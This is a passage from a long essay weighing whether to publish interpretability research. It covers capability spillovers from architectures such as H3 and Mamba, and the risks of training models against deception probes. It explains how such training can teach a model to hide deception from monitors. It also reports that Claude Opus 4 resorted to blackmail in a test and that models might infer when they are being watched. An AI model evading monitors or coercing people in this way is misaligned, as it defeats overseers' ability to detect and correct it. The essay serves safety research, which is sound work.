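The gain was smaller on ordinary text. At 355 million parameters, Hyena roughly matched a transformer (perplexity of 9.2 versus 9.1) with about 18% fewer training operations (3.93 × 10¹⁹ versus 4.77 × 10¹⁹). The paper reports this reduction as 20%. In the smaller comparison, a Hyena model with 153 million parameters and a transformer with 125 million used almost the same number of operations.

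Hyena's fewer operations did not always make it faster, either. It used the hardware less efficiently, and became faster than FlashAttention, a highly optimised version of attention, only at a sequence length somewhere between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. At 64,000 tokens it was 100 times as fast. Poli and colleagues did not test any language model with more than a billion parameters, and they called their results promising rather than conclusive.

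They also found that architectures ranked in the same order on the artificial tasks as on the Pile. This may be the paper's most useful result for a designer, because training a two-layer model on a toy task takes very little compute. When the task predicts performance on real text, a designer can use it to reject bad ideas before starting a large run.

### How much did interpretability contribute?

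Both papers credit earlier work generously. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about H3, quotes Hyena's acknowledgement that the work "would not have been possible without" several earlier contributions, including research on the mechanisms of transformers. For the two capabilities papers that Hobbhahn and Chan mentioned, the researchers also confirmed that they had drawn on such research.

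An acknowledgement shows that people read a paper and liked it. It doesn't show what they would have done otherwise, and there are several reasons to think they might have reached something similar:

- Associative recall came from a 2016 paper on neural network memory, six years before the work on induction heads. Studying how models perform toy tasks was not new.
- H3's multiplications came from linear attention, an older attempt to make attention cheaper.
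- Much of the H3 paper describes FlashConv, an algorithm for running state space models efficiently on graphics processors. It owes nothing to interpretability.
- Another attention-free architecture, RWKV-4, had a "token shift" that did a similar job to H3's shift component.

However, *Mamba-3 Part 1*, a 2026 post by the developers of a later architecture, traces H3's shift component to Anthropic's work on "smeared" induction heads. In that work, Olsson and colleagues tested whether induction heads cause in-context learning. They altered the architecture to mix information about the previous token into each token's record automatically, so that induction heads could form more easily. H3's designers got their idea from this control experiment, which a reviewer who read only the paper's main claims could easily have overlooked.

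H3's designers also did not need the main claim to be correct. Later research weakened the idea that induction heads account for most in-context learning, but that did not undo H3's improvement over earlier state space models. A wrong explanation can still suggest a good design, and designers can test whether it works. People who use an explanation to certify that a model is safe have no such check. A preliminary finding may therefore be useful for capabilities well before it is reliable enough to use for safety.

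Lawrence Chan, commenting on the case study, was not very worried. He said that other researchers had credited interpretability for their advances before, but as far as he knew, none of those advances had contributed to state-of-the-art models or persisted as models grew. He cited the "Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton's argument that simple methods with more computation beat methods that build in human insight. He also cautioned that few capability advances of any kind survive, so each failure is weak evidence, and that a single one that did survive might have a very large effect. He thought H3 should not change anyone's mind much in either direction. The post's writer also doubted that H3 or Hyena would shorten timelines much, but took the risks of publishing more seriously after learning about them.

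A reviewer can make the disagreement more concrete by converting a gain into time. Suppose, only for illustration, that the computation needed to train a model of a given quality halves every year. An 18% saving is then worth

log(1/0.82) / log 2 ≈ 0.29 years,

or a little over three months. Suppose also that the architecture has a one in ten chance of working at large scale, and that there is an even chance nobody would have found it without the interpretability paper. The expected acceleration is then about five days. If somebody would have found it later anyway, the gain lasts only until they do. All of these inputs are guesses, and an average can conceal a rare large effect, but two reviewers who disagree can at least find out which number they disagree about.

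### What became of the architectures

H3 and Hyena did not replace the transformer. Their successor Mamba did better, according to its developers. The Gradient's *Mamba Explained* quotes their claim that a Mamba model with 3 billion parameters matched transformers twice its size. AI21 then trained Jamba, a hybrid of Mamba and attention layers that uses 12 billion of its 52 billion parameters at a time. According to *ophiology or how the mamba architecture works*, Jamba's benchmark scores were comparable to those of Llama-2 70B, a much larger transformer.

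After reading the Mamba paper, Chan called this line of work the strongest argument that interpretability has concrete capabilities externalities. He had argued that such advances were extremely unlikely to improve frontier models, and he said this argument now seemed substantially weaker. He still doubted that interpretability deserved much of the credit.

H3's shift component outlasted H3 itself and developed into the "short convolution", which mixes each token with the few before it. *Mamba-3 Part 1* describes this as a core component of most high-performing linear models (those whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text) and says it repeatedly improved performance. So an idea with roots in an interpretability experiment was still widely used more than three years later, which is better than Chan's first comment would suggest.

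Mamba-3 drops the short convolution. Its developers changed how the state updates and found that adding the convolution back made the model slightly worse. Without it, small models had more trouble learning artificial recall tasks, but retrieval from realistic text did not suffer. Designers had used the artificial tasks to help choose architectures in 2022 and 2023, but here results on those tasks no longer matched the results developers care about. The three main changes in Mamba-3 came from control theory and the older literature on state space models.

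Mamba-3 is much faster than a transformer on long texts. In the developers' test with models of roughly 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, reading 16,384 tokens and generating another 16,384 took 141 seconds with the basic version of Mamba-3 and 977 seconds with a transformer. With 512 tokens, the times were almost equal. Transformers remain better at retrieving details because they store the whole text, while a state space model has to compress it. The developers expect future language models to combine linear layers with attention.

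So the induction-head work probably made a modest contribution to architectures that need less compute. It is harder to say how much those architectures have improved the strongest models, partly because the companies that build those models publish few details of their design.

### Other cases of analysis leading to improvement

Potts thinks it is unfair to say interpretability has not improved models, and that H3 is one of many examples where it has. He says induction heads also helped produce Based, another efficient architecture. He also points to attention sinks. The weights an attention head assigns must add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to copy often puts most of its weight on a token that carries little meaning, such as the first. Potts says that studying this and other oddities of attention has led to "numerous fundamental improvements".

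Whether these count as externalities of interpretability depends on how broadly one defines the field. Potts describes the work on attention as free-form analysis that mixes intuition with experiment, but argues that it is still interpretability. However, an engineer can find an attention sink by plotting the attention weights, and might do so while trying to fix a slow or unstable model. That kind of analysis would continue even if a laboratory stopped publishing its mechanistic research.

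| Case | What the analysis found | What improved | Source of the idea |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zeiler and Fergus, 2013 | Which inputs an image classifier responded to | The classifier | Interpretability proper |
| H3 and Hyena | How attention heads recall earlier tokens | Speed on long texts | Interpretability proper, plus older work on toy tasks and linear attention |
| Register tokens | Where image models store intermediate results | Vision transformers | Interpretability, as Potts counts it |
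| Attention sinks | Heads give large weights to unimportant tokens | Attention | General analysis |
| Position encodings | Fixed position labels work badly on long texts | Length of text a model can handle | General analysis |
| Mamba-3 | Generating text leaves hardware idle | Accuracy and speed of generation | Control theory and engineering |

The improvements with the clearest effect on today's large models are in the rows marked "general analysis". Position encodings tell a transformer what order its tokens come in, and Potts says better ones helped make very long prompts possible. This suggests that a paper's label is a poor guide to its effect on capabilities. Stephen Casper, one of the researchers whose opinions Hobbhahn and Chan collected, made a similar point when he asked whether interpretability was the right category to worry about. Basic machine learning research carries the same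 risk whatever its authors call it, and the risk varies widely between kinds of interpretability research.

Some companies now offer interpretability to developers as a way to improve models. This is evidence that somebody expects the third route to work, but weaker evidence that it does, since companies have an interest in reporting successes. Measuring the contribution would require giving two teams the same model, budget and goal, and letting only one use the interpretability tools. The comparison of auditors with and without natural language autoencoders had this form. Reviewers would learn more from a similar trial for ordinary model improvement than from companies' reports of success.

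### The "one tech tree" argument

All of these cases come from a period when interpretability was weak. The most serious worry about publishing is that they provide little evidence about what happens when interpretability becomes strong.

Lucius, another researcher Hobbhahn and Chan consulted, thought interpretability had not improved capabilities because it was "really bad". He thought that aligning a model and detecting deception require understanding language models well enough to write a C program by hand that performs about as well as GPT-2 without any training. Nobody is close to this, but anyone who could do it would know which parts of a model's computation are necessary and which are waste. People found current architectures mostly by guesswork, and Lucius saw little sign that these architectures are near the limit of what the hardware and data allow. He therefore expected that level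 of insight to carry a high risk of massive capability gains.

A commenter on the post summarised the idea as "all one tech tree", after the charts in strategy games that show which inventions a player needs before others become available. The commenter thought that the theory of neural networks has no separate branches for building strong AI and for directing it, just as quantum mechanics has none for bombs and reactors. Some insights may help one goal a little more than the other, but people may not find out which until years after publication.

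Hobbhahn and Chan think interpretability's effect on capabilities is probably proportional to its usefulness for alignment. If so, the effect may have been small so far only because the tools are too far behind the state of the art. Neel Nanda told them that he also expects usefulness for alignment and effect on capabilities to be correlated, though he thinks interpretability is much better on balance than most capabilities work.

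If the argument is right, a laboratory should be suspicious of a finding that looks very useful for alignment and harmless for capabilities. As interpretability methods improve, it should also give less weight to the field's good record. But even if a finding's effects on alignment and capabilities are proportional, one may be much larger than the other, and the decision to publish depends on their ratio.

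### Replies to the argument

Hobbhahn and Chan point out that most capability advances came from high-level insights combined with trial and error, without a detailed understanding of networks. If developers can improve models quickly by adding computation and trying variations, a lack of understanding may not be what limits them. It may well be what limits alignment, where researchers have no simple score to optimize. The same insight would then be more useful for alignment than for capabilities.

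This is a good reply, but someone who believes in one tech tree would also have predicted a past full of trial and error, since no better method was available. Potts also objects that interpretability doesn't have to produce the kind of insight the Bitter Lesson counts against, which is insight that builds human knowledge into a model. Better position encodings contained no human knowledge about language, and they scaled. In the discussion under the case study, people listed other additions to neural networks that have lasted, including attention, skip connections (which carry information past a layer unchanged) and layer normalisation (which keeps activations in a manageable range). These are all small and general. The short convolution is too, which may explain why it outlived the architecture it came from.

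A second argument in that discussion came from a commenter who thought interpretability was bad on balance, because any advance can serve either capabilities or alignment, and capabilities research is easier and has more people working on it. They also claimed that papers using interpretability for capabilities greatly outnumbered those using it for alignment. Somebody replied that the conclusion doesn't follow, because if a problem is easy because it has many solutions, one more solution helps little, while a workable approach to a hard problem may help a great deal. Neither of them had measurements. The reply is also weaker if the easy improvements run out, because developers would then have more use for understanding their models.

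Casper offers a different reason for optimism, which is that interpretable models have often performed worse. He lists several techniques that tend to make networks easier to interpret but somewhat reduce their performance. They include disentanglement, which pushes a network to represent separate concepts separately, and modularity, which divides it into parts with distinct jobs. He suggests that publishing work on such techniques might be especially important.

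His point is persuasive for research that changes how people build or train a model. It has little bearing on research that only analyses an existing model, such as work on probes, circuits and sparse autoencoders. Casper himself makes exceptions for model editing and some architectures. A reviewer can usually determine whether his point holds for a particular method by measuring general performance before and after applying it.

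The remaining reply is that interpretability will produce capability gains, but that these would be better gains to have. Hobbhahn and Chan imagine a breakthrough on superposition that makes transformers more efficient and easier to interpret. A world with such models might be safer than one where developers reached the same capabilities through scale alone. But Hobbhahn and Chan expect that others would quickly modify the architecture by trial and error and make it less interpretable again.

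The history of H3 gives this reply little support. Its designers started with a mechanism that people understood in transformers, but the layer they produced has no attention weights to inspect. A transformer keeps a separate record for each token, so a researcher can see which tokens a head copies from, while a state space model like H3 compresses everything into one state. Researchers may learn to interpret such states well, but they have to adapt their tools first. Understanding the mechanism helped the designers build the architecture, but it did not obviously make the trained models easier to understand.

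Nanda would like interpretability to make models more steerable, for example by assisting the stage of training in which people rate a model's answers. He expects this to help capabilities as well as alignment, but still thinks it is important to try. He also worries that it might damage the interpretability methods and make the remaining failures harder to see. The case that such work will produce more controllable systems is stronger than it is for H3, because the researchers are trying to improve control.

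Given these replies, a typical paper is unlikely to have a large effect on capabilities. The replies are less reassuring about a paper that explains much more of a network than was possible before, because none of the past cases resembles it.

### What a reviewer can ask

A reviewer can answer these questions without forecasting the whole field, but one who has never trained a large model should ask a colleague who has.

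1. Who would use this to improve a model, and what would they change? The answer might be "an architecture designer would add this operation" or "a training team would find broken tasks sooner". If an experienced engineer can't think of anything after an hour, that is moderately good evidence that the effect is small.

2. Does the paper contain a cheap test that predicts performance on real tasks? Recall tasks were useful to the designers of H3 and Hyena because they could run them on two-layer models. A test like this can spread even if the explanation behind it is wrong.

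3. Did any experiment change the architecture or the training? The reviewer should read the controls and appendices as carefully as the main result, since the smeared heads were a control.

4. What happened to general performance? The paper should report an ordinary capability score next to the safety score. A method that improves deception detection and leaves everything else unchanged is a different case from one that improves both.

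5. Does the gain grow or shrink with size? Two model sizes are much better than one. The reviewer should also check whether the gain survives in a model that already has the usual components, as H3's advantage over Gated State Spaces mostly did not once both had attention layers.

6. Would the result help a capabilities researcher who learned nothing about how the model works? This is close to a question that Nanda thinks is worth asking, and it picks out recipes and ready-made improvements. He considers the more indirect effects too hard to track.

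7. Who else is close? Other groups may be approaching the same improvement from a different direction, as RWKV's developers did with token shift. Engineers often get there without any interpretability, so the reviewer should look outside the field as well.

8. How far beyond published methods does this go? For another circuit in a small model, the field's record is a reasonable guide. If the method would let somebody rewrite a substantial part of a modern model by hand, the reviewer should give that record very little weight and ask for a second opinion before anyone circulates a draft.

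## Checking for harms other than faster capabilities

Publishing a finding can do harm even if it never makes a model more capable. A deception detector, for example, would help designers little in building a stronger model, but developers could use it to build models that look safer than they are.

### Detectors that become training targets

Suppose an exam has fifty questions from a course that could have supplied thousands. A student who scores 90% probably knows most of the course. But if somebody leaks the questions, a student can get the same score by memorising the answers, so a high score is no longer good evidence that a student knows the course.

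Training a model against a detector can have the same effect. Suppose a probe scores the model for deception, and training changes the model's parameters to lower that score. The score falls if the model becomes less deceptive, but it also falls if the model stays as deceptive as before and its activations change so that the probe misses the deception. Training favours whichever change is easier to reach.

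Training models against a deception detector can destroy most of the evidence that the detector provides. Suppose one model in ten is deceptive, and the detector catches 80% of deceptive models and never flags an honest one. A model that passes then has about a 2% chance of being deceptive (0.02/0.92). If developers train every model against the detector, and afterward none of the deceptive models has become honest but the detector catches only 5% of them, a passing model has about a 9.5% chance of being deceptive (0.095/0.995), close to the 10% chance before the test.

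Anthropic described a similar result on its Alignment Science blog in May 2026. Its researchers trained a model to behave well in ethical dilemmas resembling those in one of the company's misalignment tests. The model did better on that test but no better in automated audits that the training had not targeted. Anthropic considers such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

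### The dispute over training on internals

Many people in AI safety think developers should never use interpretability in training. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Steven Byrnes, 2026) quotes two of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2022 that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly produces unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. Zvi Mowshowitz called using interpretability in training "the most forbidden technique" in 2025. He thinks developers should train only on a model's outputs, because they need interpretability tools to find out when it misbehaves.

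Even people who favour such training accept that simple versions fail. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the example of a model that is trained on maths answers written in pirate speak and learns both the maths and the pirate speak. A developer could try to block the direction in the network that corresponds to pirate speak, but pirate speak still helps the model fit the data, so the model finds another way to represent it.

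In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda argues for more research on this subject. Using a model's internals may make it much easier to specify some goals, such as behaving well for the right reasons and not just because somebody is watching. He also notes that developers already train on behaviour and then test behaviour, and he sees no fundamental reason to treat internals differently.

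He expects a detector to be more likely to keep working if the model has an acceptable alternative to evading it. If a model can solve a coding task either honestly or by exploiting a loophole, the detector only has to be harder to evade than the honest solution is to learn. He worries more about developers who keep retraining the probe while the model trains, because this may produce a model that no probe can read.

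The best evidence for his side is *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), in which a team at Goodfire used probes to reduce hallucinations, or false claims, in the open model Gemma-3-12B. One set of probes flagged likely hallucinations, and the model chose whether to keep, retract or correct each one. Other probes scored the retractions and corrections, and the team used these scores as the reward in training. To make the probes harder to evade, the team computed the scores from a frozen copy of the original model, whose activations the training could not change.

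After 360 training steps, the scoring probes worked about as well on the trained model as on the frozen copy, and the model made about as many factual claims as before. Learning the intended behaviour was apparently easier than fooling the probes. This is encouraging, but the probe comparison used a single training run, and Prasad and colleagues say more optimisation might change the result. Hallucination is also an easier case than deception, because people can check a factual claim without trusting the probe.

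The low cost will also tempt developers. In the experiment, computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 if a large model had checked claims by searching the web.

Critics in the discussion under Nanda's post mostly objected to losing a model's internals as a held-out test. Developers who train on behaviour can still check the model's written reasoning and then its internals, but if they train on the internals, they have no deeper level left to check. One critic also expected developers to assume that a useful method is safe until somebody proves otherwise. Nanda replied that "internals" covers many things, and that a method which defeats one kind of probe may leave other tools working. He also doubted that developers had much of a test to lose yet, since he trusted no existing lie detector.

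Byrnes agrees with the critics about language models but makes an exception for a special case. He argues that in the human brain, the system that learns what to want is separate from the system that learns what is true, so a reward that depends on someone's beliefs doesn't directly change those beliefs to fool whatever is reading them. He has since added that such a system could still find an evasive plan by chance and learn to repeat it. Nobody knows how to build a competitive language model with this separation, so his argument gives little reason to think that publishing a probe is safer today.

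The critics have a strong argument against using these methods on the most capable models now, but a weaker one against publishing research on whether the methods break detectors, because developers may try them regardless. A paper that proposes using a detector as a training reward should at least include a check like the one in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025), which trains a model against one set of probes and tests it with probes that weren't used in training.

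This harm mostly comes from outputs that produce a score, such as detectors, benchmarks and collections of test scenarios. A description of a circuit carries much less of it unless someone can turn the description into a score. How much a laboratory gains by withholding part of a detector depends on the part:

- **The probe's weights.** Withholding these gives little protection. A probe fits only one model, and anyone with that model and some labelled examples can train another.
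- **The threshold.** This gives even less, because training can use the raw score.
- **The test cases.** This helps more. Hobbhahn and Chan recommend keeping some evaluations in reserve in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*. But Anthropic's training cases only resembled its test and still spoiled it, so a laboratory should hold back whole types of test and not just extra questions of a published type.

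Goodfire suggests using fast interpretability tools in training and keeping slower, more thorough ones for testing. It admits that the most successful tools share assumptions about how networks represent concepts, so a model that learned to evade one might evade several. Keeping a detector secret also doesn't stop the laboratory that owns it from using it in training.

### Weaker safeguards on open models

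Anyone can modify a model whose parameters are public, and knowledge of its internals can help them weaken its safeguards.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem in publishing *Alignment Pretraining*, although their work was about training data rather than model internals. They found that developers can make a model more or less aligned by adding documents about AI to its training data. They gave three reasons for expecting publication to have mainly good effects: the harmful use had a modest effect compared with the beneficial one, people who wanted a misaligned model could get one by simpler means, and any method of shaping a model's values carries the same risk.

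The first reason is persuasive because the team measured both effects. The second is a claim about what difference publishing would make, which a reviewer can check by asking whether the simpler means work as well and need as few resources. The third is weak because a risk still matters when many methods share it. When a paper is about internals, its authors can add that developers need to know how fragile their safeguards are before releasing a model, because they cannot recall it afterwards.

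The risk is greatest for findings about the safeguards of a particular public model and for software that applies those findings. General work on how networks represent concepts carries much less risk. Withholding the software will stop some people who could not write it themselves, but not a competent engineer who has read a full description. If the description is itself dangerous, the laboratory has to withhold that too.

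### Models that learn from the research

Language models learn from text that includes research about language models. Hobbhahn and Chan warned in 2023 that future models would be able to read how they work and how people measure their safety. There is now some evidence that text about AI changes how models behave.

Tice and colleagues trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. One used ordinary web text, and another used the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two used ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and behaved badly for one model and well for the other. The team tested each model on thousands of questions that described a scenario and offered one aligned and one misaligned action. Some questions were based on articles and others on textbooks. The synthetic documents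 covered situations like those in the article-based questions, but the team wrote none for the textbook-based questions.

| Training data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

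The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones, and a larger one than filtering. They still mattered after the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. After this stage, the model trained on bad examples was also less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text, although adding the bad examples late in training could have a lasting effect.

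These were small models answering two-option questions, so the percentages may not apply to a modern assistant. But Anthropic has reached a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 4. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), the company thinks the model resorted to blackmail in a test mainly because it had trained on internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. Anthropic also reports that training on stories about admirable AIs improves alignment.

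This evidence is mostly about how text affects a model's inclinations. The filter removed fiction and news as well as research, so we don't know how much safety papers contributed, and one more paper about a circuit is unlikely to make a measurable difference. A paper might do more harm if a model learns from it how people examine models. Tice and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that detailed discussion of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning could help the model infer when they are watching. Descriptions of test scenarios are probably riskier than descriptions of probes, because a model can recognise a scenario from its prompt but may have little control over its own activations.

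Developers could filter such material out of the training data. In the experiment, the filter flagged 9.3% of the main training documents, and average performance on seven capability tests fell only from 49% to 48%. Tice and colleagues propose adding good examples and filtering selectively, and they cite earlier work in which careful filtering kept models from learning chosen technical topics. But filters will miss some documents, as Hobbhahn and Chan expected, and a deployed model that can search the web may find the paper there.

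The concern here is with full test scenarios, transcripts, monitoring instructions and large sets of synthetic misbehaviour. Keeping these off the open web removes much of the risk, and human readers lose little because they can usually understand a method from one or two examples. Other people will still summarise and discuss the general idea. Tice and colleagues released about 11 billion tokens of synthetic documents, including the misaligned ones. These let other researchers repeat the experiment, but anyone who collects them for ordinary training without checking could accidentally do the same.

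### Hype and false assurance

Interpretability research can attract money to AI by making it more exciting. A commenter on Nanda's post said the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration seemed to have impressed a lot of venture capitalists. Hobbhahn and Chan thought interpretability created much less hype than new models do, and that this hype might even draw some researchers away from capabilities work. Hype probably should not determine whether a laboratory publishes.

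Exaggerated claims about safety are more serious. In *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Goodfire looks forward to tools that trace problems to their causes and fix them with "surgical edits", but says success is not guaranteed. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes a case study in which attempts at near-complete understanding were useless and a much simpler method worked. People who hear only the ambitious claims may relax other precautions too early.

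A correct number can also mislead. Prasad and colleagues report a 58% reduction in hallucinations, which their abstract says requires running the model together with the probes. Only 10 percentage points came from the trained model alone, so someone who used it without the probes would get only a 10-point reduction. Inserting corrections into the text as the model wrote it contributed 35 points by making the rest of the answer more careful, and the corrections themselves contributed 13.

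Their hallucination probe is another example. In validation it had an AUC of 0.94, meaning it scored a random hallucination above a random true claim 94% of the time. In use, with a fixed threshold, it caught only 56% of the trained model's hallucinations. The two numbers measure different things, but a reader who saw only the first would probably expect the probe to miss far fewer hallucinations.

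Deception probes also have the problem that deception takes many forms. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) evaluates probes on ten datasets and argues for detectors that target particular kinds of deception. It reports results for the probe with the best average and for the best probe on each dataset. A reviewer should not treat the per-dataset results as expected performance, because a user would have to know in advance which kind of deception to look for.

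*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tests whether probes still work when a model answers in eight unusual styles, including slang, sarcasm and Shakespearean English. It also compares the probes with a simple classifier that uses only the words of the answer. Readers need that comparison to tell whether a probe detects anything in the model's internals that the text doesn't already reveal.

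False assurance comes mainly from detectors, safety scores and summaries of a model's internal assessment. Withholding part of the work usually makes this problem worse, because readers need the threshold to work out how often a detector misses and the data to look for cases where it fails. But developers can train on whatever outsiders can check, which is a reason to keep test cases secret. A laboratory can partly meet both needs by publishing the error rates and known failures and giving the secret cases to an independent examiner. Otherwise it should make a weaker claim about what the detector shows.

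## Turning the estimates into a rule

After estimating a paper's benefit to alignment, its effect on capabilities and its other harms, a laboratory still has to decide whether to publish it. A written rule would save researchers from arguing every case from scratch. People have proposed several, but each gets some important cases wrong.

### Why principles are hard to state

Findings that help alignment more also tend to help capabilities more, so a rule against publishing anything that helps capabilities would also hold back much of what helps alignment. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, a 2023 forum post, adds that no finding is helpful or harmful in itself. It compares research to a strategy game in which players unlock technologies, some leading to a safe superintelligence and others to a dangerous one. The same move can be good or bad depending on what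 the other players want and which technologies they already have. A rule based only on a finding's content ignores these circumstances, but a rule that accounts for them goes out of date as the field changes.

The term "dual-use" is ambiguous, so two reviewers can agree that a probe is dual-use and mean different things by it. According to the post, people use the term for a technology that directly serves good and bad ends (as nuclear technology does), for one that advances both alignment and capabilities as researchers measure them today, and for one that is a prerequisite for good and bad technologies later.

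Many effects also take years to appear. Few readers of the induction-head paper in 2022 could have guessed that one of its control experiments would still be influencing efficient architectures years later. Ngo argued in reply to Charbel-Raphaël that new science has uses no one can foresee, and this applies to harms as well as benefits. *Thorny Roses* (2023), a paper on dual use in language research, describes the same difficulty in earlier work on "forbidden knowledge" in machine learning. When the main use of a result is beneficial, a reviewer can only guess how likely a destructive use is.

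*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* points out that a few findings probably carry most of the impact. Suppose that 99 papers in 100 each advance capabilities by one day, and the other advances them by six months. That one paper accounts for about 65% of the total effect. A laboratory that has published fifty papers from this pool has about a 60% chance of never having published the bad one, so it can learn very little from its clean record. Hobbhahn and Chan add that the benefits are also concentrated in a few findings. A reviewer who blocked everything that might have a large impact would therefore lose much of the benefit too.

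Publication is also irreversible, because people keep copies of papers and remember methods. A laboratory that has withheld a finding can still publish it next year, so waiting can be worthwhile even when publishing looks slightly good. Suppose a finding has a 70% chance of being worth +1 and a 30% chance of being worth −2. Publishing now is worth +0.1 on average. If the laboratory could find out within six months whether the finding was beneficial, and publish only if it was, waiting would be worth 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, assuming the delay reduced the benefit by a tenth. But waiting helps only if the laboratory learns something in those six months, and many effects take years to show. A laboratory that waits should therefore be able to name the experiment or colleague that would change its mind.

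Finally, detailed criteria can be dangerous to publish. A rule like "Be careful with foundational insights" is safe to publish but gives reviewers little help. A list of the specific mechanisms that would make training cheaper would help them much more, but it would also help anyone looking for a research project. This may be why outsiders know little about how laboratories decide what to publish. Anthropic, for one, has said little about its criteria.

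### A ratio and a threshold

*Dual-Useness is a Ratio* argues that people should ask how much a technique contributes to alignment and how much to capabilities, rather than which of the two it belongs to. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training. The writer thinks RLHF contributes to both but has a poor ratio, because it helps a lot with the alignment a company needs to sell a product and much less with the alignment needed to stop a superintelligence from killing everyone. Gooen and Shovelain had earlier built a similar formal model in *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects*. Their model limits how much knowledge about general AI a safety project may produce for each unit of safety knowledge.

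The following model is simpler and is only an illustration. Suppose that publishing a finding is expected to bring alignment research forward by *a* months and capabilities by *c* months. Let *v* be the value of getting a month of alignment progress sooner, and *w* the cost of getting a month of capabilities progress sooner. The laboratory should publish if

a × v > c × w,

which, when *c* and *v* are positive, is the same as

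a / c > w / v.

Two reviewers can agree about every experiment in a paper and still disagree about whether to publish it. The right side of the rule depends on how they weigh the harm of faster capabilities against the benefit of faster alignment, which the paper's findings don't settle. A paper with *a* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.1 has a ratio of 5. A reviewer who thinks a month of faster capabilities does three times as much harm as a month of faster alignment does good has a threshold of 3 and would publish it. A colleague who thinks it does ten times as much harm has a threshold of 10 and would withhold it.

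The model is easy to extend to the harms that don't involve faster capabilities, such as developers training against a published detector. The reviewer adds their expected cost, *h*, to the right side of the first inequality:

a × v > c × w + h.

One commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post argues that the ratio must nearly always favour publishing, because far fewer people work on interpretability than on capabilities. The 2023 forum post about dual use gives rough figures of 300 alignment researchers and 300,000 people working on AI. On those figures, a paper that saves each group one person-year of work moves alignment forward by 1/300 of a year (a little over a day) and AI as a whole by less than two minutes.

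This argument works for findings that save somebody a particular piece of work once, but not for findings that people can reuse. If a new architecture makes training 10% cheaper, every developer who adopts it saves 10%, however many developers there are. The short convolution was a reusable improvement like this. A reviewer therefore shouldn't assume that *c* is tiny just because the capabilities field is huge.

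The model also wrongly treats capabilities as one quantity. *differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* describes a project to improve how well language models reason about questions with no answer key, such as those in philosophy. Its researchers expect such reasoning to help safety more than ordinary capabilities research does. If they are right, a month of progress on this skill has a low *w*, or even a negative one. But most researchers can find a reason to think the capability they work on is especially helpful to safety, so a reviewer should want evidence before lowering *w* for a particular paper.

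*v* and *w* can change over time. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* points out that if someone will deploy an extremely powerful AI regardless, interpretability becomes more valuable and its side effects matter less. A paper that fails the test one year could therefore pass it a few years later.

### Do deeper findings need more secrecy?

Many people's first instinct is to publish shallow findings and withhold deep ones. The model supports this only under a particular assumption.

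Suppose that both effects grow in proportion to the depth of the insight, *d*, so that *a* = 0.1*d* and *c* = 0.02*d*. The ratio *a*/*c* is then 5 at every depth, so a laboratory with a threshold of 3 should publish everything, and one with a threshold of 10 should publish nothing. Depth doesn't change which decision is right, but deeper insights still deserve a longer review because a mistake about them has larger consequences.

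Suppose instead that *c* rises faster than *a*, for instance as *c* = 0.002*d*². The table compares the two cases with a threshold of 3, so the net value in months of alignment progress is *a* − 3*c*.

| Depth | *a* | *c*, proportional | Net value | *c*, rising faster | Net value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | +0.04 | 0.002 | +0.094 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.2 | +0.4 | 0.2 | +0.4 |
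| 100 | 10 | 2 | +4 | 20 | −50 |

The second case is the only one in which the laboratory should withhold research above a certain depth, which is about 17. So anyone who proposes a rule based on depth needs a reason to think that deep insights benefit capabilities disproportionately.

One plausible reason for a jump in *c* is that interpretability tools may start to work on the strongest models. While they work only on small or old models, safety researchers can learn from them, but the engineers who build the strongest models have little use for them. Once the tools work on current models, those engineers can use them too. In that case, the jump depends on how close the tools are to working on the newest models, so a fairly shallow tool that does could be riskier than a profound result about a toy network.

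The opposite assumption is also plausible, because designers may be able to use a preliminary explanation, as they did with H3, well before it is reliable enough for safety work. Capability gains would then come early and most of the alignment benefit late, as Soares expects. The ratio would be worst for partial understanding and improve as the science matures. In that case, it would be a mistake to release early results freely and become stricter later, although a field that withheld all its early results might never reach the mature ones.

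Nobody has measured which of these curves is right, and the right one may differ between topics. A laboratory that wants to use depth as a criterion should at least say which curve it is assuming.

### When others will find the same thing

Withholding a finding keeps it private only until somebody else discovers and releases it. Like depth, the prospect of rediscovery mainly changes the stakes, because it shrinks *a* and *c* together and leaves the ratio roughly unchanged.

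The ratio does change when the two groups would rediscover the finding at different speeds. Suppose each month of access brings alignment forward by 0.1 months and capabilities by 0.05 months.

| Safety researchers would find it in | Capabilities researchers would find it in | *a* | *c* | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 12 months | 1.2 | 0.6 | 2 |
| 4 months | 4 months | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 |
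| 12 months | 4 months | 1.2 | 0.2 | 6 |
| 4 months | 12 months | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 |

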